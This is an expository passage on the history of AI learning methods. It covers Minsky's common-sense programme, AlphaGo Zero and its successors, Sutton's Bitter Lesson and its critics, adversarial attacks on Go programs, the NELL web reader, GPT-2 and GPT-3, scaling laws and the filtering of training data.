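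For example, a simulated child wants a block but works out that it is too far away. A critic detects the impasse, and the system switches from thinking about space to thinking about people, so the child considers asking a playmate for the block. If the playmate wants it too, another critic prompts a switch to bargaining, and the child offers a different block in exchange.

A system of this kind also needs a way to choose the right method for each problem. Minsky suggested choosing by the number of causes and the size of their effects. Statistics and neural networks suit problems with many causes that each have a small effect, such as recognising a texture. Logic suits problems with a few causes that each have a large effect, such as checking a program that a single wrong bit can make fail. Reasoning from similar cases suits problems in between.

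The plan accepted that people would enter knowledge by hand. Minsky guessed that humanlike reasoning might need only a few dozen million items of knowledge, and Cyc eventually reached about 30 million assertions. If his guess was right, a shortage of facts was not Cyc's main problem, which fits his view that knowledge is useless without ways to apply it. But then people also have to supply those ways and the critics that choose between them. Two researchers at the meeting, Ashwin Ram and Larry Birnbaum, objected that it was still unclear what the components would be.

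The plan included better tests than Cyc's. Sloman proposed a graded series of tasks, starting with climbing a ladder to fetch a box from a shelf. In later tasks, the ladder is in the wrong place or has loose rungs, and the machine has to explain why it moved the ladder or refuses to climb it. The project's goal was to reach the common sense of a typical child of four or five.

Singh's doctoral thesis described two robots that reasoned about situations like the one with the blocks. He also started Open Mind Common Sense, which collected everyday facts from volunteers over the web. Both parts of the programme worked, but neither came close to a system that could keep adding ways of thinking for itself. By the standard Minsky applied to baby machines, his own approach also made some progress and then stopped, though it too had only a small team and a limited trial.

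### His prediction about neural networks

In the same draft, an imaginary programmer asks Minsky about very large neural networks and machines that collect huge amounts of statistical data. He replies that they can learn to do useful things, but that he expects them to "never develop much cleverness", because they represent everything they learn as numbers. Until people gave them higher reflective levels, they would be unable to represent the concepts needed to understand what the numbers meant. (He also doubted that a machine could pick up common sense from the Web, because writers leave out what everyone knows.)

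The prediction has held up poorly. In July 2025, for example, a language model from Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Like other neural networks, it stores what it has learnt as numerical weights. Such models may still lack other abilities, but it is hard to deny that solving new olympiad problems takes some cleverness.

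Minsky's defenders can point to his condition about reflective levels. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, notice mistakes and try another approach, much as he wanted mental critics to do. But the same network writes and checks the reasoning, using the same weights, and nobody had to give it a separate level with its own symbolic descriptions. Minsky seems to have been right that reflection helps, but his reason for expecting numerical representations to fall short looks wrong.

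Language models do not refute Minsky's case against baby machines that start from scratch, because they learn from text whose authors already had concepts such as "object", "behind" and "still there". Drescher's program had to build its concept of an object from what its robot saw and touched.

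## AlphaGo Zero and Sutton's Bitter Lesson

Like Drescher's program, AlphaGo Zero learnt only from what happened when it acted, but on a far larger scale. DeepMind, an AI company in London owned by Google, built it in 2017 to play Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to try to surround the most territory. The program started with random moves and played millions of games against itself. Within three days it was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, used computer Go to argue that general methods and more computation beat human knowledge in the long run. Critics replied that people had built a lot into these programs.

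### Search and learning in a loop

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a program that combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result for the player to move, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

The search looks ahead by running 1,600 simulations for each move. A simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to a running average for every move along the way. At each step the simulation takes the move with the highest score:

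score = Q + k · P · √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it and k is a constant. The second part of the score is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. Suppose k is 1 and the search has visited two moves 100 times between them:

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
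| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.1 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The next simulation tries B. When the search ends, it converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π. If B keeps doing well, π will favour B, even though the network gave it only a 10% probability.

The program chooses the moves for both sides this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is +1 for positions where the winner was to move and −1 for the others. Training adjusts the network's weights θ by gradient descent to reduce the loss:

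l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

- (z − v)² is the error in predicting the winner. If v was 0.2 and the player won, it is 0.64.
- −π · log p is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match those of the search. If p is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and π is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), it is about 1.14, and it would fall to 0.80 if p were equal to π.
- c‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights times 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

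The network therefore learns to immediately give the answer that the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. The next search uses this better network, so it finds stronger moves, which become the next targets.

The value term has the same weakness as Friedberg's success counts, because every position in a won game gets the same credit, including those that followed a blunder. But the network is trained on millions of positions and must fit them all with the same weights, so many of these errors average out. The search also supplies a separate correction for every move, so the program doesn't learn only from the game's result. Because the opponent is always about as strong as the program itself, self-play provides the graded sequence of problems that Minsky thought a learner would need.

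### Three days and forty days

In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games and trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions each. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in 2016. At the end of the run, DeepMind played the two programs against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

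After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, like a human beginner. Later it found many of the corner sequences that professionals play, and then came to prefer some that were previously unknown. It was slow to understand ladders (capturing sequences that can run across the board), although people learn them early.

DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days and 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same learning method but had started from human games.

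The final ratings also show how much the search contributed. They use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero loses 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, that gap makes the full program a favourite over the network alone by about 200,000 to 1. Yet the network alone, playing whichever move it rates highest, is almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan was with search. During training, the network must have absorbed much of what the search found. We can't tell from this comparison how well the network would have learnt without search, because the search produced its training targets.

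### The network trained on human games

To compare self-play with imitation, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design on amateur games from an online Go server. On professional games, this network predicted the move played 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-taught network from the three-day run. The self-taught network was better at predicting who would win those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. It also became the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training.

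This shows that a program can play better than people without imitating them well, but not that human games are a harmful starting point. The 89–11 result against Master comes closer to testing that, but Master also had handcrafted inputs and an older way of evaluating positions, which was to play fast games out to the end, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human data.

### What people built in

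Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that the program used, meaning whatever someone would have to replace before it could learn a different game of this type:

1. The rules, which tell the search which moves are legal and what position each move leads to.
2. A scoring method that a computer can apply to any finished position, even if the players have left dead stones on the board.
3. The shape of the board, since the network takes its input as a 19-by-19 image.
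4. The symmetries of Go. A rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original, so the designers turned each training position into eight. They also presented every position from the point of view of the player to move.

The tree search would remain if the game changed, so it is not on this list, but it is still built-in structure. So is the network's design, which came from image recognition. When DeepMind compared designs on the same set of games, switching to the newer type of network, which has connections that skip layers, added over 600 Elo points. Combining the move and value networks into one added about 600 more.

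The designers also used a preliminary run to tune the search settings, then tuned them again before the 40-day run. Each run took place without human intervention, but only after a lot of engineering.

### What AlphaZero and MuZero removed

Later in 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It learnt Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) separately with almost the same settings. They stopped using board symmetries, which don't hold in chess because pawns only move forward. They also stopped tuning the search for each game, apart from scaling the random noise that makes the program try new moves.

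In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Some chess players objected that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish, which had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed one minute per move. DeepMind later published the results of a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

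*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that AlphaZero was slightly better at Go than AlphaGo Zero even though it didn't use the board's symmetries. It won 60 games out of 100 against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. But it had trained on 21 million games, compared with 4.9 million for that version, so the result suggests that more data can make up for missing knowledge, not that the knowledge was useless.

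Some of the remaining structure made little difference. AlphaZero's designers had arranged the possible chess moves in layers that matched the board. When they replaced the layers with a plain list of moves, the program trained slightly more slowly but ended up almost as strong.

MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, no longer uses the rules to look ahead. Instead it learns three functions: one turns the current position into a list of numbers, another predicts how that list will change after a given move and what reward will follow, and the last estimates move probabilities and a value from the list. The search uses these predictions in place of the real game. Training compares the predictions with what happened over the next few moves, but the numbers don't have to describe the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a record for average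 performance on 57 Atari video games.

| Built-in structure | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries | yes | no | no |
| Rules for looking ahead | yes | yes | no, learnt |
| Legal moves in the current position | yes | yes | yes |
| Scoring of finished games | yes | yes | yes |
| Network suited to a grid | yes | yes | yes |
| Tree search | yes | yes | yes |

MuZero still needed a working copy of each game that enforced the rules and reported the result. People can also learn a game this way, but few problems outside games come with a program that can judge millions of attempts.

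### Marcus's argument for innate structure

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, called this an overstatement. He treats a system's abilities as the product of its experience and its innate algorithms, forms of representation and knowledge. A true blank slate would have no innate knowledge or representations and only a minimal learning rule. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go, a board-shaped input, symmetries and a tree search, and its designers knew which of these a Go program would need.

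Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with a system DeepMind built in 2015 to play Atari games. That system received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick movements, with no rules, symmetries or tree search. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried it on Go, failed and did not report the failure, though he has no direct evidence of this. He argues that if the Atari system could not have mastered Go, AlphaGo Zero owes part of its strength to the extra structure. AlphaGo Zero loses 2,130 Elo points without search, which supports his argument.

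Marcus admits that his case for building in more is weaker. He proposes ten things that an AI system might need from the start, including representations of objects, causality, and a way to distinguish a kind of thing from an individual example. In a 2017 debate, the neural network researcher Yann LeCun said that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus points out that LeCun's best-known invention, the convolutional network, builds in one of them. It applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in an image, so it can recognise an object wherever it appears. Drescher's program had no such structure, so it had to learn about each cell separately.

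Marcus also predicted that a system for both board games and Atari would probably need more innate machinery than either existing system had. MuZero counts against this. It had more built in than the Atari system but less than AlphaZero, because it learnt to predict the effects of its moves. (Its designers still used different settings for the two kinds of game, such as far fewer simulations per move on Atari.)

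Supporters of the learning approach can reply that tree search is a general method and contains no knowledge of Go. Sutton takes this position when he names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale arbitrarily with computation. This answers the charge that DeepMind built expertise about Go into the program, but it doesn't make the program a blank slate. Tree search is also less general than learning, because it needs separate choices, a way to predict what each choice leads to, and enough time to compare them. AlphaZero's success shows that its structure is enough for games of skill between two players who can see everything on the board. As Marcus says, that is weak evidence about other kinds of problems.

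### How odd play beats superhuman programs

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, but volunteers built similar programs. KataGo, one of the strongest, also learns by self-play but adds some Go-specific inputs and training targets. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could also use that copy to predict KataGo's replies.

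The first attack on KataGo relied on the computer scoring rules. The attacker passed early, KataGo passed too, and the game ended before KataGo had removed stones that human players would have agreed were dead. Go players dismissed this as a technicality. The next attack won by capturing stones. The attacker makes a small group that is safe from capture, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. This attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that are normally superhuman. Giving KataGo more search made the attack less successful but did not stop it.

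The attacking program is a poor player that loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learnt the ring attack from its games and used it without a computer's help to beat top programs, including Leela Zero. Leela Zero is an independent reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero's method, so KataGo's additional features can't fully explain the weakness.

In 2024 Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was already in use, as KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. The researchers also trained a version against a series of new attackers, and built another with a vision transformer in case the weakness came from convolution. Some defences stopped the old attacks, but a newly trained attacker still won most of its games against each one, usually with another kind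 of ring.

A program that learns from its own games trains mostly on the positions its own style of play produces. Large rings open to capture are probably rare among them, because a strong opponent would not play the weak moves that lead there. Li and Teng's result about universal predictors applies here too, since an error in rare positions hardly affects the average loss. Self-play finds weaknesses that the current version of the program can exploit, and the attacker could find others because it was trained only to beat one fixed opponent.

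People probably have blind spots too, but these are harder to find because nobody can play millions of games against a Go master who never changes. Still, amateurs can see that the ring is in danger without having met thousands of examples, because they understand what makes any group safe. KataGo seems to have learnt something narrower that works in nearly all the positions it meets. Its superhuman results against ordinary opponents therefore don't guarantee that it will play well in unusual positions, even in a game whose rules never change.

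### What Sutton claims

Sutton writes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers plan as if they will always have about as much of it as they have now, so they try to improve their programs by adding what they know. This helps at first and is satisfying, but later progress stalls, and the breakthrough eventually comes from increasing the computation used for search and learning. He gives four examples:

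| Field | What people built in | What won |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | understanding of the game's special structure | deep search |
| Go | human knowledge meant to reduce the need for search | search and self-play |
| Speech recognition | knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | statistical models, then deep learning |
| Computer vision | edges, simple shapes and handmade features | deep networks |

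Sutton concludes that people should build into a system only the methods for finding and representing the complexity of the world. He argues that the system should discover even simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries for itself.

The chess example is less clear than Sutton suggests. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched on an enormous scale. But according to Silver and colleagues, programs of that kind also evaluated positions using features designed by grandmasters, and used many chess-specific tricks to decide what to search. Deep Blue is therefore evidence for combining search with human knowledge, and gives little support to the learning approach because, as Sutton acknowledges, learning played only a small part in it.

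Go fits Sutton's pattern better, though he goes too far in calling all the efforts to use human knowledge irrelevant or worse. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learnt to imitate expert moves, but eighteen months later AlphaGo Zero learnt without them.

Chess after AlphaZero shows that knowledge of a field can remain useful in one part of a program while learning replaces it in another. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and in 2024 they removed the last of the handwritten evaluation code. They kept the specialised search, and Stockfish is still among the strongest chess programs.

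Sutton's choice of examples is also selective, because all four are fields in which a general method won, and he doesn't count general methods that failed. Friedberg's Learner was very general, but more computation would not have made it a practical way to write programs. Longer training would not have helped the perceptron with parity either. Sutton recommends methods that keep improving with more computation, but often nobody knows in advance which ones will. And because he says "ultimately", a defender can always reply that a failed prediction needs more time, much as Cyc's defenders could always ask for more assertions.

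### Whether scale is enough

"The bitter lesson" often refers to a stronger claim than Sutton's, that current learning methods will reach AGI if people supply enough data and computation, with no important new ideas. *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* (2025), a blog post, mentions two articles about new language models, titled "GPT-4: The Bitterer Lesson" and "Grok 3: Another Win For The Bitter Lesson". The physicist Michael Nielsen summarises the lesson as the repeated defeat of expert knowledge by "brute force computation, notably search and learning". Sutton uses "brute force" in his essay only when reporting what disappointed chess researchers said about the winning program.

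Sutton compares general methods with built-in knowledge. He never says that any existing method is sufficient or that people should stop inventing new ones, and a general method can still be a bad one. It is debatable whether language models fit his lesson, because they learn from text that people wrote, whereas his own later research programme relies on an agent's experience.

Of the three claims about the learning approach, "The Bitter Lesson" most strongly supports the necessity claim, because it argues that the contents of minds are too complex for people to write in. It does not support the single-method claim, since it recommends both search and learning. It barely addresses the light-engineering claim, because it does not discuss how much work it takes to find a method that scales.

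### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in a blog post called *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved into the design of networks and the preparation of their training data. His main example was the convolutional network, whose designers built in the fact that an object remains the same object when it moves across an image. Sutton himself writes that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariances, though by his argument even these should eventually be removed.

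In 2020, researchers at Google showed that vision transformers, which don't assume that nearby pixels belong together, could beat convolutional networks if they trained on enough images. With fewer images, the convolutional networks did better. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, explains that the assumption can help with photographs, where neighbouring pixels are usually related, but hinder with QR codes, where a pixel is little help in predicting the one next to it. So built-in structure can replace data when its assumptions hold, but it becomes a limit once there is enough data to learn something better. This is close to what Sutton predicts, though it also makes the structure worth having when data are scarce.

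Brooks also wanted to count all the resources that learning uses. He said that networks needed far more examples than a person does, and that the computation used a great deal of electricity, which few organisations could afford. He doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper as fast as before. AlphaZero illustrates how much computation learning can require, as it learnt chess in nine hours only because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. These objections matter to anyone who has to pay for a system or choose a research project, but they don't show that handmade knowledge would work better than learning if computation were plentiful, which is the condition Sutton has in mind.

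Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, object to generality itself in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and argue that a system with limited resources does better if it concentrates on fewer tasks. AlphaZero fits both their view and Sutton's. Its training method was general enough for three games, but DeepMind used it to train a separate network for each, and none could play the other two.

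### Who writes the learning methods

People invented every method that Sutton praises, including tree search, self-play, hidden Markov models (the statistical models that won in speech recognition) and deep networks. People also designed the better network that gained AlphaGo Zero 1,200 points. This is a strong objection to the light-engineering claim, because if progress depends on someone thinking of a better learner, nobody can simply build one and wait.

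The objection that people also design learning methods is weaker against Sutton's essay. A programmer who writes "the queen is worth nine pawns" supplies a fact about chess, while one who writes a learning rule supplies a way to discover such facts in many games. Sutton opposes only the first kind of work. The distinction is less clear for techniques such as convolution, which is general but contains a fact about images.

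A consistent follower of Sutton's lesson might want machines to discover the learning methods too. In 2021, John Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google ran an automated search through small programs for rules to train game-playing agents. Starting from scratch, the search rediscovered a standard method called temporal-difference learning. But the team had chosen the building blocks so that the possible programs would include known methods, which raises Campaigne's old worry about building in the answer.

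Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in 2025 by letting a large population of agents learn in many environments and adjusting the learning rule itself according to how well the agents did. They reported that the resulting rule beat all existing rules, including MuZero's, on the standard Atari games. People no longer wrote the rule, but they still chose the environments, the form the rule could take and the method for improving it.

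## Learning from web text: NELL and large language models

AlphaGo Zero could produce its own training data because a computer can simulate a game of Go. No program can simulate everyday life this way, but people have written about it at great length. In his 2005 draft on common sense, Minsky had an imaginary entrepreneur ask why a machine couldn't simply extract its knowledge from the Web. Minsky agreed that the Web contains more knowledge than any one person could learn, but objected that it leaves out the knowledge a reader needs to understand it.

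His example is a four-sentence children's story. Jack invites Mary to his party. She wonders if he would like a kite, then shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. A reader works out that it is probably a birthday party, that Mary needs a present, that kites cost money and that coins would have rattled, none of which is stated in the story. Everyone knows these things, so people hardly ever write them down, which is also why Cyc's staff spent decades typing them in.

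Two kinds of system later learnt from the Web on a large scale. Systems such as NELL collected the facts that pages state. Large language models learnt to predict what comes next in a text, and have proved much better at inferring what writers leave out.

### NELL's four learners

Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) in January 2010 and ran it around the clock. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, gave it two daily tasks: to read the Web to add facts to a growing store, and to learn to read better than the day before. They expected this to work because many facts appear on the Web repeatedly in different words.

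People supplied 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which sport a team plays. They gave 10 to 15 examples of each, and specified which categories exclude one another and what kinds of thing each relation connects. The data were 500 million web pages and the results of web searches. Four learners proposed new facts:

| Learner | Evidence it used | Example |
|---|---|---|
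| Text patterns | words around a phrase | "mayor of X" suggests that X is a city |
| Page structure | lists and tables | an unknown name in a list of birds is probably a bird |
| Word form | endings, capitals and words in the phrase | a name ending in "peak" is probably a mountain |
| Rules | facts already in the store | an athlete in the NBA plays basketball |

NELL accepted a fact if one learner gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several learners proposed it with less confidence. The learner that used text patterns calculated the probability as 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where c is the number of patterns that picked out the phrase. Three patterns give 0.875, so a fact supported only by patterns needed at least four. Every accepted fact became a training example for the next round.

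Learning many categories together was meant to keep this loop under control. Slides by Mitchell (2010), who led the project, show what can happen to a program that learns only about cities. It starts with Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Cupertino, and learns the patterns "mayor of X" and "live in X". The second pattern also matches "live in denial", so the program adds "denial" to its list of cities. From "denial" it learns the pattern "traits such as X", which leads it to add "anxiety" and "selfishness". A program that also learns about emotions, and has been told that no emotion is a city, can reject "denial" before it leads to the other errors.

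### Errors that fed on themselves

In its first 67 days NELL accepted 242,453 facts. Carlson and colleagues estimated how many were right by checking 100 from each third of the run. The last two columns of this table apply their percentages to the totals:

| Rounds | Facts accepted | Share correct | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 79,700 | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 55,300 | about 22,600 |
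| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 43,400 | about 32,700 |

NELL kept accepting facts at almost the same rate, but the number of correct ones fell by nearly half. Some of the decline was unavoidable, because NELL found the easiest facts first. The rest happened because earlier mistakes led to new ones. With samples of 100, each percentage could be off by up to ten points.

The best-known mistake began with "cookies", which NELL had correctly classified as baked goods. Web pages often say that cookies are enabled in a browser, so the pattern learner treated "X are enabled in" as a sign of baked goods and proposed "persistent cookies". The word-form learner classified the phrase the same way because it ended in "cookies", and NELL accepted it on the evidence of both learners. Agreement protects well against mistakes when learners make independent errors, since two learners that are each wrong one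 time in ten are both wrong only one time in a hundred. But these two had learnt from the same ambiguous word, so the second added almost no evidence. NELL later classified computer files as baked goods as well, because people delete both files and cookies.

The first version of NELL could not withdraw a fact once it had accepted it. People already checked the inference rules it proposed and rejected about 8% of them. A late 2010 news story, Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, reports that the team had also begun spending a few minutes every two weeks correcting errors. The public later helped through a website, and by round 802 people had sent in 85,088 corrections.

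With this help NELL improved for years. Tests of versions from 2010 to 2016 found that its most confident new facts became more accurate. By July 2017 it held about 117 million candidate facts, though it had high confidence in only 3% of them. But people had kept adding new learners and new kinds of task. NELL proposed new relations itself, and people filtered them before it could use them. It did not detect when it had found nearly every country, so it kept looking. Its later additions to the list of emotions included "incredible lightness" and "nonopprobriousness". It also had no way to represent time or space, and its procedure for finding noun phrases never changed, however much it read. The project stopped collecting facts in about 2018 or 2019.

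NELL does not overcome Minsky's objection, because it depended on the Web repeating a fact many times, and people seldom state the facts Mary's story relies on.

### Predicting the next word

A language model starts with no categories or relations. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training lowers the average penalty, or loss, over all D tokens in the data:

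loss = −(1/D) × Σ ln p(token t | the tokens before it)

Backpropagation then adjusts the network's weights. The text itself contains the right answer at every step, so nobody has to label anything.

Suppose that Mary's story continues "The bank was", and the next word is "empty". A model that gives "empty" a probability of 5% gets a penalty of 3.0, while one that gives it 60% gets 0.5. The fact that coins rattle, so a silent bank has none in it, helps a model make the better prediction. The writer left this fact out, but it determined the next word. Over billions of pages, training favours whatever lets the network predict the consequences of facts that writers leave out. Some of those facts are stated elsewhere, for example in answers to children's questions.

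A network also keeps distinctions that NELL's categories discarded. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that when an abstraction treats two different situations as the same, no later reasoning can recover the difference. NELL's category "baked good" had this problem because NELL applied it to the word "cookies" wherever the word appeared. A language model predicts different words after "cookies are enabled" and "cookies are in the oven", and training penalizes it for confusing the two.

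Minsky was still right that text gives a distorted picture of the world. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme showed in 2013 that writers mention murder far more often than breathing. A model that learns only how often people mention things would get how often they happen badly wrong. The training objective also rewards any regularity that improves prediction, even a superficial one. A model might predict "empty" because the word often appears near "piggy bank", without having learnt anything about coins.

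### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) showed that a model trained to predict the next word could learn skills it had not been specifically trained for. It had 1.5 billion weights and learnt from about eight million web pages. It answered questions about a given passage about as well as several older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 example questions. It was poor at translating and summarising.

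GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Given a few examples of a task in its input, it could often complete the next one correctly without any change to its weights. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got fewer than one in ten five-digit sums right, so it had not learnt a method that works for any length.

Winograd schemas are a fairly direct test of Minsky's objection. Each is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only by using unstated knowledge. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" must mean the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" must mean the suitcase. GPT-2 resolved 71% of a standard set and GPT-3 nearly 90%, compared with about half for guessing.

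Part of this success may have come from cues in the wording. On WinoGrande, a larger set whose makers had filtered out sentences with such cues, GPT-3 scored 78% after seeing some examples, while people score 94%. OpenAI also found that nearly half the original schemas might have appeared in GPT-3's training text, though leaving those out lowered its score by only about three points. Even so, GPT-3 did far better than chance on sentences that require unstated knowledge. So by 2020, Minsky's claim that the Web leaves out common sense was no longer a good reason to think a machine could not learn it there.

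### How the loss falls with size and data

Before GPT-3, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the network, the data and the computation grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a network of unlimited size and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

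DeepMind had already built Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. The team now trained Chinchilla, with a quarter of the weights and nearly five times the data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the two needed similar amounts of computation. For Chinchilla the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

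For Gopher it gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on nearly every test. Kaplan's team had recommended putting most extra computation into larger networks, while Hoffmann's recommended increasing weights and data in equal proportion. Later work traced much of the disagreement to the smaller models in the Kaplan study and to how it counted weights and computation.

The published fit was also wrong. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, recovered the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the formula did not fit them well. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Epoch's values change the balance between the terms:

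| | Floor E | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, published fit | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla, published fit | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Gopher, corrected fit | 1.82 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla, corrected fit | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

The corrected fit still favours Chinchilla, but it halves the advantage.

In the formula, the loss keeps falling as the network and its training data grow, but more and more slowly. With the corrected values, halving the part of the loss due to limited size takes about seven times as many weights, and halving the part due to limited data takes nearly seven times as many tokens. More computation also cannot make up for a shortage of text. If Chinchilla's network grew without limit but its data stayed the same, the loss would fall only from 1.97 to 1.89.

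The formula predicts the average loss over all tokens, which gives little indication of what a model can do. A small drop in loss can come from placing commas correctly or from learning to follow an argument. The formula's constants also depend on the training text, so choosing better pages can have the same effect as using more computation.

### From crawl to training set

Most training text starts with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has been copying web pages since 2008. Much of what it collects is menus, advertising, lists of keywords and repeated boilerplate. A typical process has five steps:

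1. Extract the main text from each page and drop the menus and code.
2. Keep the wanted languages, and remove pages that fail simple tests, such as having too few lines that end in punctuation.
3. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates.
4. Score the remaining pages with a trained quality filter and keep the best.
5. Mix the result with books, code, scientific papers and other sources.

Comparing every pair of pages to find near-duplicates would take far too long. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face used a shortcut called MinHash to build FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens released in 2024. For each page, they computed 112 numbers from its five-word sequences. The chance that two pages match on any one number is s, the share of their sequences that they have in common. The researchers divided the numbers into 14 groups of eight and treated two pages as duplicates if all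 eight numbers matched in at least one group. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is 5% when s is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75 and over 99.9% when it is 0.9.

When Penedo's team removed duplicates across all the crawls together, the oldest crawls lost over 90% of their text, and models trained on the result barely improved. In one old crawl, the text the program kept was worse than the text it removed. It contained more advertising and more lists of keywords, perhaps because good pages stay online and turn up in many crawls. The team went back to removing duplicates within each crawl separately.

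For the mix, people decide how often the model sees each source. GPT-3's designers made these choices:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training | Times seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| Two collections of books | 67 billion | 16% | 1.9 and 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

Mixing the sources in proportion to their size would have made Wikipedia 0.6% of the total. People had also filtered the pages linked from Reddit, since users had voted for each link.

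### What good selection is worth

DataComp-LM (2024), a benchmark by Jeffrey Li and colleagues, isolates the effect of training data. Each team selects text from the same pool of 240 trillion tokens, then trains a standard model with standard code. The organisers' best selection kept less than 2% of the pool. A model with seven billion weights, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens mostly from this selection, scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. That was 6.6 percentage points higher than the previous best model trained on fully public data, and training it took 40% less computation.

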